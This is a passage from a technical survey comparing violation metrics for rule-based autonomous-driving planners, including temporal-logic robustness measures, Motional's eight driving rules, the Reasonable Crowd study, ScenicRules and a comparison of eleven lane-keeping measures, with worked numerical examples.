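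Reyes Castro and colleagues also define an untimed version of their metric, in which each deleted state counts once. When applied to the sequence of labels, it counts unbroken stretches of violation, so both swerves get the same score. Once the car has crossed the line, driving the rest of the street on the wrong side doesn't increase the score.

### When only the crossing is forbidden

Some rules forbid an event rather than a condition. If a car may not change lanes, then neither lane is wrong in itself, only the step from one to the other. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that the deletion formula handles such rules badly. To repair a drive with one forbidden lane change, one can delete either everything before the change or everything after it, so the score is

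$$\lambda = \min(d_{\text{before}},\, d_{\text{after}})$$

In a 20-second drive, a lane change at the halfway point scores 10, and the same lane change one second before the end scores 1. A planner that minimises this score will move the forbidden lane change to the beginning or end of its planning period, though this doesn't make the violation any smaller.

Their replacement penalizes the time the car spends in a state that breaks the rule whatever comes next, and adds exactly 1 for each forbidden transition. Counting transitions is reasonable because a lane change has no natural magnitude, and a designer who wants fewer of them needs a metric that goes up by one each time. The 2013 experiments had in effect already done this by penalizing each crossing once. But a count needs to be paired with a timed rule, such as the direction rule in those experiments, because a count alone does not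 penalize the car for failing to return.

The new definition also reduced the computation needed for planning. The earlier automaton grows exponentially with the length of the rules, which makes frequent replanning impractical. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues consider only rules that can be checked on pairs of successive labels, so they need no automaton. But when a rule contains forbidden transitions, they can no longer guarantee that the solution converges to the optimum.

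They tested the planner on a road with a solid centre line and an improperly parked vehicle. The rules to stay in lane and to keep out of a clearance zone around the vehicle had equal priority and weight, and both were scored by how long they were violated. After 40 rounds of sampling, the best drives had combined levels of 12.7 and 11.9, depending on how the planner connected its samples. Neither drive hit anything or left the road. Because the total counts only time, it favours a car that passes 10 centimetres from the parked vehicle for 3 seconds over one that leaves a metre of clearance and spends 5 seconds across the line.

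The search method can also account for how deep a violation is. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that their algorithm accepts other violation metrics if the values for successive motions add up to the value for the whole drive. Integrated excess meets this condition, so a planner of the same design could score each motion in metre-seconds. Peak excess does not, because the peak for a whole drive is the largest of its motions' peaks, not their sum.

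### Penalties from outside the logic

The formula "always in the right lane" does not specify how heavily to penalise each second outside the lane, or how to weigh a line crossing against wrong-way driving. Schlüter, Schillinger and Bürger (2018) address such choices in *On the Design of Penalty Structures for Minimum-Violation LTL Motion Planning*. Halder and Althoff (2022), in *Minimum-Violation Velocity Planning with Temporal Logic Constraints*, cite them for the objection that linear temporal logic has no violation measure of its own, so one "must be found manually". Halder and colleagues cite the same work when they criticise planners based on weighted automata for using measures "not inherent to the logic itself", which in their view severely limits the planners' usefulness.

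Both papers prefer signal temporal logic, which states rules as inequalities between measured quantities, such as "speed below 50 km/h". Its built-in score, robustness, is positive when the car keeps the rule and negative when it breaks it. For a broken "always" rule, standard robustness records only the peak violation, whether or not the car slows down again. Halder and Althoff called this counterintuitive and used the integrated excess instead. Time robustness, the logic's measure of duration, would not have helped with the two swerves because, like the level of unsafety, it ignores how severe the violation is.

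Their planner sets the speed of an autonomous shuttle along a fixed path, subject to 32 rules in strict order. In one simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in and a crash is unavoidable. Every candidate speed profile then breaks the rule that the shuttle must stand still after a crash, and the planner picks the one that stops the shuttle soonest. This behaviour is sensible, but it depends on a metric that they too had to choose by hand. The objection to the 2013 penalties is fair, but changing the logic only partly answers it. Signal temporal logic adds the size of the excess, which the labels did not record.

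### A tolerance for every rule

Marking each moment as violated or not is still common, including in the per-step costs of some learning agents. Hajieghrary and colleagues penalise squared excess while planning, but they grade the finished drives with a separate evaluator that has 25 rules. Every 0.1 seconds, it marks each rule as violated or not. If a rule is broken at $N$ of the $T$ steps in a drive, its compliance score is

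$$c = 100\left(1 - \frac{N}{T}\right)$$

This is the duration of the violation as a share of the drive. The scenarios last about 18.7 seconds, so each violating step adds roughly half a percentage point, however large the violation.

A table of tolerances determines what counts as a violation. Many of the tolerances are tightened by a common strictness factor of 1.25. The team ran 150 scenarios from Waymo's public driving data and compared the planner with a replay of the human driver. Six of the rules show how much the thresholds differ.

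| Rule | A step is a violation if | Human (%) | Planner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | speed is more than 0.8 m/s over the limit | 99.50 | 97.25 |
| Drivable surface | the nearest lane point is more than 5 m away | 100.00 | 97.94 |
| Non-traversable surface | the car is over the road edge at all | 99.98 | 97.12 |
| Lateral clearance | the gap to an object is under 1.25 m | 54.99 | 56.85 |
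| Stop sign | the car is within 5 m and faster than 0.5 m/s | 99.07 | 98.79 |
| Traffic light | the car is within 15 m of a red light and faster than 1 m/s | 97.82 | 98.11 |

The speed tolerance is 2.9 km/h, so a car that drives 2.8 km/h over the limit from start to finish gets a perfect score. In 18.7 seconds it travels over 14 metres farther than a car driving at the limit. The planner's squared penalty favours this kind of long, slight speeding. Above the tolerance, a time step at 3 km/h over the limit counts the same as one at 30 km/h over, which favours speeding briefly by a large amount.

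None of the 25 rules forbids crossing a centre line as such. Both swerves past the parked vehicle would satisfy the drivable-surface rule, because the oncoming lane has lane points too. The deep swerve could score better, since it leaves 1.2 metres more room beside the vehicle.

Under the stop-sign rule, as the table defines it, a car that stops can accumulate more violating steps than one that runs the sign. A car that runs the sign at 10 m/s covers the last 5 metres in half a second, which gives 5 violating steps. A car that brakes at 2 m/s² and stops at the sign enters the zone at 4.5 m/s and takes about 2 seconds to slow to 0.5 m/s, which gives about 20. The red-light rule has the same form.

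Across the 16 safety and regulatory rules that do not depend on the human's path, the planner averaged 93.6% and the human 93.7%, but the planner did clearly worse on some individual rules. Converted to time, its scores mean that it spent about 0.5 seconds per scenario above the speed tolerance, compared with 0.1 for the human, and about 0.5 seconds over the road edge, compared with almost none for the human. On the speed rule and two surface rules, the planner's losses averaged 4.8 percentage points in the half of the scenarios where its path differed most from the human's, and zero in the other half. The score can't distinguish a wheel that brushes the road edge from a car that leaves the road, although the planner logs the size of its own rule violations in every cycle.

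Even the human driver fails the lateral clearance rule 45% of the time, or for more than 8 seconds per scenario. The 1.25-metre threshold is a more likely cause than the one Hajieghrary and colleagues mainly give, which is dividing by all the steps in a drive instead of only those where the rule applies. A larger divisor can only raise a compliance score, and drivers on city streets routinely pass within 1.25 metres of something.

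## Motional's eight driving rules: a different metric for each rule

Hajieghrary and colleagues score all 25 rules of their evaluator by the share of time steps in violation. Five years earlier, a team at Motional and Boston University published eight driving rules whose metrics differ from rule to rule. The score for pedestrian clearance depends only on the worst instant, while every second over the line adds to the score for lane keeping. The formulas are in the appendix of *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, by Wei Xiao, Noushin Mehdipour, Anne Collin, Calin Belta, Emilio Frazzoli and others. Xiao and colleagues reused them in a follow-up later in 2021.

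### From one instant to the whole trajectory

The team calculates each score in three steps, and every result lies between 0 and 1. The pedestrian rule shows all three. In the team's simulations, the car must leave a gap of 1 metre plus 0.067 metres for each metre per second of speed. If $d_i(t)$ is the gap to pedestrian $i$ and $v(t)$ the car's speed in m/s, the violation at one instant is

$$\varrho_i(t) = \left(\frac{\max(0,\; 1 + 0.067\,v(t) - d_i(t))}{1.67}\right)^2$$

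The divisor is the required gap at the car's top speed of 10 m/s. The second step gives one value per pedestrian, the worst instant of the trajectory, and the third combines the $n$ pedestrians:

$$\rho_i = \max_t \varrho_i(t), \qquad P = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \rho_i}$$

Suppose a car passes a lone pedestrian at 5 m/s with 0.67 metres of clearance. The rule requires 1.34 metres, so the shortfall is 0.67 metres and the score is 0.67/1.67 ≈ 0.4. With only one pedestrian, the root cancels the square, so the score is the peak shortfall as a fraction of 1.67 metres.

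Lane keeping involves no other road users, so it needs no third step. If $x(t)$ is the excess divided by its normalising constant, the score is the root of the time-averaged square:

$$P = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T x(t)^2\,dt}$$

The rules on speed, comfort and the drivable area use the same formula. For moving vehicles, the team averages the squared shortfalls on the left, on the right and in front, then averages over time and over the $m$ other vehicles, and takes the root at the end:

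$$P = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \frac{x_{i,\text{left}}^2 + x_{i,\text{right}}^2 + x_{i,\text{front}}^2}{3}\,dt}$$

| Rule | Excess ($v$ in m/s) | Divided by | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance to pedestrians | metres short of 1 + 0.067$v$ | 1.67 m | worst instant |
| Clearance to parked cars | metres short of 0.3 + 0.13$v$ | 1.6 m | worst instant |
| Clearance to moving vehicles | metres short of 0.5 + 0.036$v$ at each side and 1 + 2$v$ in front | 0.86 m, 21 m | average |
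| Drivable area | metres over the edge | twice the largest possible overhang | average |
| Lane keeping | metres over the lines | twice the largest possible overhang | average |
| Maximum speed | m/s above 7 | 10 m/s | average |
| Minimum speed | m/s below 3 | 3 m/s | average |
| Comfort | acceleration above 2.5 m/s² lengthwise and 1.75 m/s² sideways | 3.5 m/s² | average |

The scores are all on a scale from 0 to 1, but some cover only part of it. A car that stands still throughout scores 1 on minimum speed, but a car at its top speed of 10 m/s scores only 0.3 on maximum speed. The printed comfort formula subtracts in the wrong order, so it penalises gentle driving. The table gives the formula the team evidently meant.

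### The case for each choice

The team does not explain why one rule uses a maximum and another an average. It criticises earlier violation scores as unsuitable for controlling a realistic vehicle because they "capture worst case scenarios and are non-differentiable", but the maximum in its own pedestrian rule has both properties.

The team's planner never minimises the violation scores. It first looks for a trajectory that obeys all eight rules. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest-ranked rules first and minimises the squares of the relaxations together with jerk and steering effort. Each relaxation loosens a condition on how fast the car may approach the edge of what a rule permits, rather than measuring how far the car goes past that edge. The team uses the scores afterwards to rank finished trajectories, so the planner's trajectory does not necessarily have the lowest score.

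The maximum is a reasonable choice for the two rules that use it. A car driving past a pedestrian or a parked car usually has one closest approach, when the danger is greatest. Averaging over a long trajectory would make a half-second close pass of a pedestrian look minor.

Duration matters for lane keeping because a car in the oncoming lane obstructs it for as long as it stays there. For speed, the squared average penalises a violation less when it is spread out over time, as squared penalties generally do. A car that crawls at 1.5 m/s for 20 seconds covers 30 metres and scores 0.5 on the minimum-speed rule. A car that waits for 10 seconds and then drives at 3 m/s for another 10 covers the same distance but scores 0.71. The formula therefore penalises creeping past an obstruction less than stopping and then driving on normally.

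Gaps between moving vehicles change all the time, and other drivers partly control them. If the score were the maximum violation, a single car cutting in could set it for the rest of the drive. But the average gives brief, extreme violations low scores. Suppose our car drives at 5 m/s with its side touching another vehicle for half a second of a 20-second trajectory. It scores 0.07, the same as if it followed that vehicle at 8.4 metres instead of the required 11 for the full 20 seconds. None of the eight rules forbids collisions separately, so the clearance scores have to cover contact as well.

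### After the closest pass, staying is free

A maximum has the opposite weakness, because it does not measure how long or how often the car breaks the rule. Once the car has passed the pedestrian at 67 centimetres, it can keep pace with them at that distance for a minute, or turn round and pass at that distance again, and its score stays at 0.4. Because the required gap shrinks as the car slows down, the car could also stop 33 centimetres from the pedestrian and wait there without raising its score.

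The rulebook in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids this by adding up the violations at all time steps for each of its four rules, including clearance to obstacles. A car that stays too close to an obstacle for longer therefore gets a higher sum. But driving past faster lowers the sum, as with integrated excess over a lane line, unless the required clearance grows enough with speed to offset the shorter time.

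### Dilution by time and by other people

Faultless driving lowers these averages, as in the speeding example. If a car scores 0.1 on lane keeping over 20 seconds, the integral in the formula is 0.1² × 20 = 0.2. If the car then drives faultlessly for a minute, the score falls to $\sqrt{0.2/80} = 0.05$.

The pedestrian score is a peak, so extra time does not lower it, but passing more pedestrians correctly does. A car that scores 0.4 for passing a lone pedestrian too closely scores $\sqrt{0.16/4} = 0.2$ if it also passes three others correctly. To reach 0.4 with four pedestrians present, a car travelling at 5 m/s would have to touch one of them, which therefore scores the same as passing a lone pedestrian at a distance of 67 centimetres.

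In the team's tests, neither effect changes the ranking, because all drives in a scenario have the same final time and road users. Dilution matters when an engineer compares drives that differ in length or number of people, or applies a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.08, the lane violation above fails in a 20-second test but passes in an 80-second one.

The length of the record can also affect the score if a trajectory ends when the car reaches its destination. In one comparison of controllers by Xiao and colleagues, the faster car finished earlier and so had a shorter record. If two cars commit the same lane violation, but one arrives after 20 seconds and the other after 25, the first scores 0.1 and the second 0.089. Driving more slowly therefore lowers the lane-keeping score, and it doesn't raise the minimum-speed score as long as the car stays above 3 m/s.

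The largest score decides among rules of equal priority, so extending two equally long trajectories by the same amount can reverse their ranking. Suppose a designer gave lane keeping and clearance to parked cars equal priority. Of two one-minute trajectories, one violates only lane keeping and scores 0.1, while the other violates only clearance and scores 0.07, so the second is better. If both continue for another minute without a fault, the lane-keeping score drops to 0.05 because it is a time average, while the clearance score stays at 0.07, and the first becomes better. This reversal cannot happen in the team's actual ranking, where lane keeping shares its level only with comfort, which is also a time average.

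### Three streets with parked cars

The team tried the scores in a pass/fail test, where a hand-drawn trajectory fails if the planner can find a better one. Of the rules, pedestrian clearance ranks highest and minimum speed lowest, with lane keeping and comfort just above minimum speed.

In the first scenario, a parked car partly blocks the lane, another vehicle drives in the next lane and a pedestrian stands nearby. The self-driving car can't keep the required gaps at the minimum speed of 3 m/s, because the gaps grow with speed. The planner therefore relaxed the minimum-speed rule and found a trajectory that broke no other rule, with a violation score of 0.539. The hand-drawn trajectory also broke only the minimum-speed rule, but it scored 0.682 and failed. At a constant speed, these scores would correspond to 1.4 m/s and 0.95 m/s, both around walking pace.

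A far smaller difference would have been enough to fail it. The team warns that rejecting every trajectory for which a slightly better one exists could fail too many, and suggests adding a "Provisional Pass" category that triggers a closer look.

The second scenario has two parked cars and two pedestrians. The planner first violated only the minimum-speed rule, with a violation score of 0.646, equivalent to driving at a steady 1.1 m/s. The team then let it leave the lane as well. The new trajectory had a modest lane-keeping score of 0.124, and its minimum-speed score fell to 0.111, equivalent to a steady 2.7 m/s, more than twice as fast as before.

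Under the team's ranking, however, the crawling trajectory is still better because it breaks only the lowest-ranked rule, minimum speed. No other metric for minimum speed could change this, since any lane-keeping score above zero outweighs it. If lane-keeping scores up to 0.124 were tolerated and counted as zero, the ranking would depend on minimum speed, and the faster trajectory would be better.

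The hand-drawn trajectory in this scenario scored 0.01 on pedestrian clearance, 0.23 on lane keeping and 0.22 on clearance to moving vehicles. It ranked below the faster trajectory, which kept the required distance from pedestrians. Under the formula, its pedestrian score means the car came about 2 centimetres too close to one or both pedestrians. Any trajectory without this violation would have ranked higher, however badly it did on the other rules.

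In the third scenario, one of the pedestrians has just got out of the parked car. The trajectory that satisfies the ranking stops behind the car and stays there, which the team considers undesirable. The hand-drawn trajectory drives past the car, scoring 0.025 on lane keeping and 0.01 on clearance to the moving vehicle. That clearance score is equivalent to a side gap 1.5 centimetres too small throughout. The hand-drawn trajectory failed because the planner found one that kept the required clearance, though it scored 0.028 on lane keeping and 0.742 on minimum speed, or about 0.8 m/s.

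Xiao and colleagues accept that these rules may not lead to reasonable driving. They propose adding a rule, "reach goal", ranked above lane keeping. This would get the car past the obstruction, but a violation of 1 or 2 centimetres could still decide the comparison.

### What human judges preferred

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested how well such rankings match people's judgement. The researchers, most of them also at Motional, built 92 simulated traffic scenarios and had the car drive through each in several ways, producing 576 trajectories in all. People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched pairs of videos of the same scenario and chose the one in each pair that showed more reasonable driving. All 65 participants reported more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and had passed a test with easy pairs. They made 40,560 judgements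 on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing these data. It ranks two trajectories by the most important rule each one breaks, and the trajectory that breaks the less important of the two is better. The sizes of the violations count only if both trajectories break the same top rule. Its rankings matched the crowd's on 78.9% of the pairs it could compare. It could not compare 118 pairs, mostly because the experts had not ranked clearance on the left against clearance on the right. When a small decision tree trained on the data settled these pairs, overall agreement was 78.4%.

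A random forest, a learned model whose decisions are hard to interpret, reached 82.3%. The median participant agreed with the crowd 84.1% of the time. Much of the remaining error came from pairs that divided the participants. The rulebook with the decision tree was right on 87% of the pairs where participants were nearly unanimous, but on only 57% of those where they were almost evenly split.

These figures are weak evidence about the choice between a peak and an average, because many pairs can be ranked just by which rules each trajectory broke. Helou and colleagues also describe what raises each score without giving the formulas. Their speed and wrong-side scores rise with both the size and the duration of the violation. Their lane-keeping score rises as the car moves further into another lane. They don't mention duration for this score, although the formula in the eight-rule set includes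 it.

In one pair of trajectories, one car changed lanes to avoid coming too close to a pedestrian on the pavement, while the other stayed in its lane and broke the clearance rule. All 14 participants preferred the car that stayed in its lane, which suggests that the required gap was too large. In another pair, 33 of 34 participants preferred the trajectory with the larger clearance violation, because the other car drove much faster. Helou and colleagues concluded that the required gap to pedestrians on the road should depend more strongly on speed.

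The problem appears with the parameters of the eight-rule set, which give a score of 0.28 to a car that passes a pedestrian at 10 m/s with a gap of 1.2 metres, and 0.32 to one that passes at 2 m/s with a gap of 0.6 metres. The slower car gets the worse score because the extra 8 m/s adds only 54 centimetres to the required gap. The cyclist rule of Hajieghrary and colleagues starts with a larger required gap, but that gap grows about as slowly, by 6 centimetres for each additional metre per second.

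In a third pair of trajectories, one had a large violation of the rule on clearance to the right, and the other had a slight violation of the higher-ranked rule to drive on the correct side of the road. All 14 participants preferred the trajectory with the slight violation, but the rulebook chose the other one. Helou and colleagues suggest tolerating violations of a higher-ranked rule when they fall below a threshold learned from data.

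The study used only two simple maps in sunny weather, with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users did not react to the car. Viewers sometimes could not tell from the videos whether a collision had happened, and they could not easily judge speed or comfort. The difficulty with speed matters for metrics because people who cannot judge speed are poor judges of whether a long, slight speeding violation is worse than a short, serious one.

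### Choosing the maximum or the sum

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) used the same data to check a newer benchmark for driving systems. The benchmark has 19 rules, and several of its metrics differ from Motional's.

| Rule | Motional's eight rules | ScenicRules |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance to pedestrians | peak | peak |
| Clearance to moving vehicles | root of time-averaged square | peak |
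| Speed limit | root of time-averaged square | square of the peak |
| Lane keeping | root of time-averaged square | violating instants |

Of the two swerves past a parked vehicle in the previous section, the deep one scores better on ScenicRules' lane-keeping metric because it is shorter, but the shallow one scores better on Motional's. The shallow swerve also scores better on ScenicRules' higher-resolution rule for the wrong side of the road, which adds up the area of the car on that side at each step.

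Users can replace these formulas. According to the ScenicRules documentation, the user writes a function that returns the violation at one time step and passes it to the software with either "max", for the worst violation, or "sum", for the total. The software also stores the score at every step, so an engineer can combine the scores differently later. The sum, like a raw count of violating instants, depends on the length of the time step. In the documentation's clearance example, the function returns only the largest shortfall among the nearby vehicles. Passing other vehicles correctly therefore doesn't lower the score, but coming too close to five vehicles at once scores the same as coming too close to one if the largest shortfall is the same.

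Chang and colleagues tested how much this choice matters on the Reasonable Crowd data. Replacing the maximum with the sum for clearance to vehicles changed the preferred trajectory in only six pairs and lowered agreement with the crowd from 80.97% to 80.92%. When they checked only whether the car's centre, instead of its whole outline, was on the correct side of the road, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell to 78.95%.

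The sum's small effect is only weak evidence that the choice of metric is harmless. The choice can only matter in pairs where clearance to vehicles decides the comparison, and the dataset was not built to contrast long, slight violations with short, severe ones. Neither metric accounts for who caused the violation. In one scenario, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default rulebook favours swerving away to increase the gap, but most participants wanted the car to hold its course.

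ScenicRules also tests driving systems by searching for situations in which they break rules. The search uses an "error value" that adds a fixed weight for each broken rule, with larger weights for more important rules. Chang and colleagues ran two driving systems through 227 scenarios, with 30 variations of each, and between 77% and 99% of the runs in each group broke at least one rule. The error value does not depend on the size of a violation. A user's choice between maximum and sum therefore does not change it, since both are above zero as soon as the car breaks the rule at a single time step.

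## Lane keeping in signal temporal logic: eleven measures compared

ScenicRules lets the user choose between the worst violation and the total. In signal temporal logic, which Halder and Althoff preferred to linear temporal logic, the standard score for the rule "always stay in the lane" depends only on the worst instant. Researchers have proposed many replacements for this score, and in 2026 Halder and colleagues compared eleven measures on lane keeping, including a new one of their own.

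### The worst instant and nothing else

For lane keeping, the measured quantity is the margin $m(t)$, the distance in metres from the car's body to the nearer lane line. It is positive while the car is inside its lane and negative once part of the body is over the line, so a margin of −0.8 metres is an excess of 0.8 metres.

Each connective has a fixed rule for combining scores. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger, while "not" flips the sign. "Always" takes the smallest value over the whole period and "eventually" the largest. The robustness of "always stay in the lane" is therefore

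$$\rho = \min_t\, m(t)$$

Halder and colleagues turn robustness into a cost by dropping the positive part and reversing the sign, $c = -\min(0, \rho)$. For an "always" rule under standard robustness, this cost is the peak violation.

The minimum makes sense for a rule that the car keeps, because only the worst instant determines how large a disturbance the car can withstand. *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) defines this kind of robustness as the largest disturbance a trajectory can withstand without breaking the rule. If the car always stays at least 0.4 metres inside its lane, a position error of up to 0.4 metres can't put it over the line.

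It also helps to find when a violation began. *FixDrive* calculates the robustness of a drive up to each time step. This running minimum never rises, so the violation begins at the first step where it reaches zero. A near miss begins where it first drops to a threshold set by the user. In the 60 km/h example, the near miss begins at step 55 and the violation at step 60.

But a planner that has to break the rule needs to compare violations. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, describe two faults in the standard score. The first, "masking", is that only the worst part of a formula counts, so improving any other part does not raise the score. The second, "locality", is that a single instant determines the score. An optimiser then has no information about how to improve the rest of the trajectory, and its solutions are sensitive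 to noise.

Locality does most harm when the car is already over the line, because the first sample of every new plan is the car's present position. If the car is 0.8 metres over, plans that steer back at once, hold course or drift anywhere up to 0.8 metres over all score −0.8. The lane rule then has no influence on the choice between them, so whether the car returns depends on lower-ranked rules such as comfort.

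### Counting steps instead of metres

Time robustness measures how far a trajectory can shift in time before the verdict on a rule changes. In *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications*, Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) study it for systems that depend on exact timing, and mention the frequent delays on Germany's railways. If a train must pass a junction between 12:00 and 12:05 and passes it at 12:03, it could pass up to two minutes earlier or later and still comply.

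For a lane rule, the calculation counts how many steps the car stays on the same side of the line. "Left-time" robustness counts forwards from each instant, "right-time" counts backwards, and "combined-time" counts in both directions. The count is negative while the car is over the line. The "always" operator then takes the smallest value, which comes from the longest episode over the line. An episode of $n$ samples scores $-(n-1)$ in left-time and right-time and about half that in combined-time.

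The score doesn't depend on the size of the excess or the number of episodes, so five one-second swerves score the same as one. A violation that lasts only a single sample scores zero under the definitions in Halder and colleagues' paper.

### Averages and sums

Mehdipour and colleagues replace the minimum with two kinds of average. If the car breaks an "always" rule at any point during a period of length $T$, the score is the average excess with a minus sign:

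$$\eta = -\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T e(t)\,dt$$

This is the integrated excess divided by the length of the period, after scaling all signals to lie between −1 and 1. If the car keeps the rule throughout, they use a geometric mean of the margins instead:

$$\eta = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \ln\bigl(1 + m(t)\bigr)\,dt\right) - 1$$

The geometric mean penalises unevenness, so a near miss lowers the score. A steady margin of 0.5 scores 0.5, but a margin of 0.9 for half the time and 0.1 for the other half scores 0.45. The team had introduced the version for sampled signals in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019).

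*Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2019) adds values up instead of averaging them. It keeps separate totals for the times when a formula holds and the times when it fails, because the two would otherwise cancel. The main aim was to give signals a higher score under "eventually" rules for reaching a goal early and staying there. In one example, two signals both have a standard robustness of 1, but the one that stays in the target range longer has a cumulative score of 7.5, while the other has 2.5. In a simulation with random disturbances, controllers designed with the cumulative score met their rule 44.9% of the time, compared with 10.5% for those designed with the standard score.

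The method helps little when a violation is unavoidable. The positive total is zero for any broken formula, and the team did not use the negative total because they had no proof linking its value to whether the formula holds. Their algorithm therefore starts by finding a trajectory that complies, which a minimum-violation planner does not have.

Halder and Althoff's 2022 planner avoids this problem by summing only the violations. This works for all their rules because each has the form "always", so a rule that is kept adds nothing to the sum.

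Finkeldei, Wolf and colleagues proposed two further measures in 2025, in *Enhanced Traffic Rule Monitoring using Model-Predictive and Duration-Aware Robustness*. For a rule broken at $N$ of $n$ samples, with excess $e_k$ at sample $k$, the costs are

$$c_{\text{duration}} = \frac{N}{n}, \qquad c_{\text{duration-severity}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k e_k$$

The first is the share of time in violation, which Hajieghrary and colleagues turn into a compliance percentage. The second is the average excess, which has the same formula as the arithmetic-geometric mean for sampled signals except when the trajectory complies with the rule.

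The power mean is more general. With its exponent set to 2, as in the traffic tests of Halder and colleagues, it gives the square root of the average squared excess. The lane-keeping formula in Motional's eight rules is the same apart from scaling.

### A limit on total time

Another approach is to write the permitted duration into the rule, which standard signal temporal logic can do for each episode separately. For example, the rule "At every moment, the car is back in its lane within two seconds" permits any violation shorter than two seconds, however often it happens. But according to *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), no standard formula can limit the total time in violation.

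Their extension, CT-STL, adds an operator that requires a condition to hold for at least a given total time within an interval. A rule that allows at most 3 seconds outside the lane in any 20 can be written as requiring at least 17 seconds inside it. With one sample per second, the robustness of this rule is the 17th-largest of the 20 margins, so the score ignores the three worst.

A car that runs 0.3 metres over the line for 6 seconds scores −0.3, and one that runs 1.5 metres over for 4 seconds scores −1.5. If the second car shortened its swerve to 3 seconds, it would comply, even if it went 3 metres over. The rule therefore gives a planner a reason to return to the lane a second sooner, but no reason to limit how far a short swerve goes over the line.

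Chen and colleagues show how several such limits can work together, using a standard for connecting generators to the power grid. In any one-minute window, the voltage may exceed 1.3 times its normal peak for at most 16 milliseconds in total, 1.4 times for 3 milliseconds and 1.7 times for 1.6 milliseconds. It may never exceed twice the normal peak. A similar lane rule could allow 6 seconds over the line, at most 2 of them more than half a metre over, and forbid crossing by more than 1.5 metres.

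### Three paths past a broken-down car

Halder and colleagues did not include CT-STL in their comparison. Their example is again the broken-down vehicle. Two of the paths have the same standard robustness, although only one returns to the lane.

The table compares all eleven measures on three made-up paths. Each path has 16 samples, 0.2 seconds apart, as in the team's traffic tests. All three cars drive in the lane with a margin of 1 metre for 5 samples, then 1 metre over the line for 5 more. For the last 6 samples, the first car is back in the lane with a 1-metre margin, the second is 20 centimetres over the line and the third is still 1 metre over. The values in the table are costs, so lower is better.

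| Measure | Cost of a broken "always" rule | Returns | Nearly returns | Stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | peak (m) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left-time, right-time | steps in the longest episode | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Combined-time | about half of that | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Duration | share of samples in violation | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Duration-severity, arithmetic-geometric mean | average excess (m) | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
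| Power mean, exponent 2 | root of average squared excess (m) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Smooth | smoothed peak (m) | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.24 |
| "New" | weighted average, mostly of the worst samples | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Space-left-time, $w$ = 15 | excess plus time in the episode | 5 | 10.2 | 11 |

The measures of time and duration don't reflect that the second car comes most of the way back. The average excess does, but it still ranks the first car ahead. Under the power mean, the two cars are almost level because 20 centimetres adds very little once squared.

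The smooth measure replaces the minimum with a function that has no kinks. Repeated samples at the peak raise the penalty slightly, but with the team's settings and 16 samples, the increase cannot exceed 28 centimetres. The measure also penalises some cars that comply. For example, a car that stays exactly 20 centimetres inside its lane receives a penalty of 0.08.

The measure labelled "New" comes from 2020 work by Varnai and Dimarogonas. In this example it gives a better score to the car that remains 20 centimetres over the line than to the one that returns to its lane. Samples well inside the lane have little weight in the average, while slight violations have enough to dilute the serious ones. This result depends on the margins, but a planner that used this measure for lane keeping could score better by staying just over the line.

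### Twenty-one paths and one intersection

Halder and colleagues tested the measures on 21 hand-drawn trajectories that fan out from left to right. They scored each set at two planning times, on a lane 6 metres wide. At the second planning time, the car is already outside the lane.

At that point, standard robustness gives the same value to all eleven trajectories that turn back towards the lane. The smooth measure gives almost identical values to nine of them. Combined-time robustness distinguishes only the three that bring the whole car back into the lane. The power mean, duration-severity and space-left-time separate the trajectories well at both times.

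At the first planning time, combined-time robustness also does not distinguish between the seven trajectories that stay in the lane. This matters less than the paper suggests, because all seven comply with the rule and the planner's cost function sets every positive score to zero.

The test checks only whether the scores differ, not whether the better manoeuvre scores better. The "New" measure would give the three paths in the table different scores but rank the first two in the wrong order.

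The team then let the planner drive through a simulated intersection under 12 ranked rules. An ambulance approaches from behind, and the car, which is about to turn left, has to make way. Later, an impatient driver cuts in. The planner computes a path for the next 3 seconds, carries out the first 0.2 seconds and plans again, 70 times in all.

With combined-time robustness, the car drove off the road and did not return. With the other measures shown, it moved to the right for the ambulance and then came back. Under standard robustness, however, the lane score stayed negative after the car left the lane, while under space-left-time the score was positive from the 45th cycle, 9 seconds in.

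The definition of combined-time robustness suggests why the car drove off the road. Once the car is outside its lane, a plan improves the score only if it gets the car back within 2.8 seconds. All other plans get the same score, however far they take the car from the lane. Lane keeping also appears to be the only one of the 12 rules that would keep the car on the road.

This comparison uses one scenario with one set of parameters. Halder and colleagues ran the measures on 1,750 further scenarios, but only to compare computing times. They do not rank the resulting trajectories because they think the quality of a solution depends heavily on the parameters and rules. Their results are good evidence against using time robustness or standard robustness alone for lane keeping, but don't show that space-left-time leads to better driving than the average excess.

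### Adding time to distance

Space-left-time robustness combines the excess at an instant with the time the car has already spent in violation. If $t_0$ is the start of the episode that contains the instant $t$, and $T$ is the length of the planning period, the cost of breaking an "always" rule works out as

$$c = \max_t \left( e(t) + w\,\frac{t - t_0}{T} \right)$$

where the maximum covers all instants in violation. The weight $w$ sets how many metres of excess are equivalent to a violation that lasts the whole planning period. With a small $w$, the planner tries to limit the size of the violation, and with a large one its duration. Dividing by $T$ makes the result independent of the time step.

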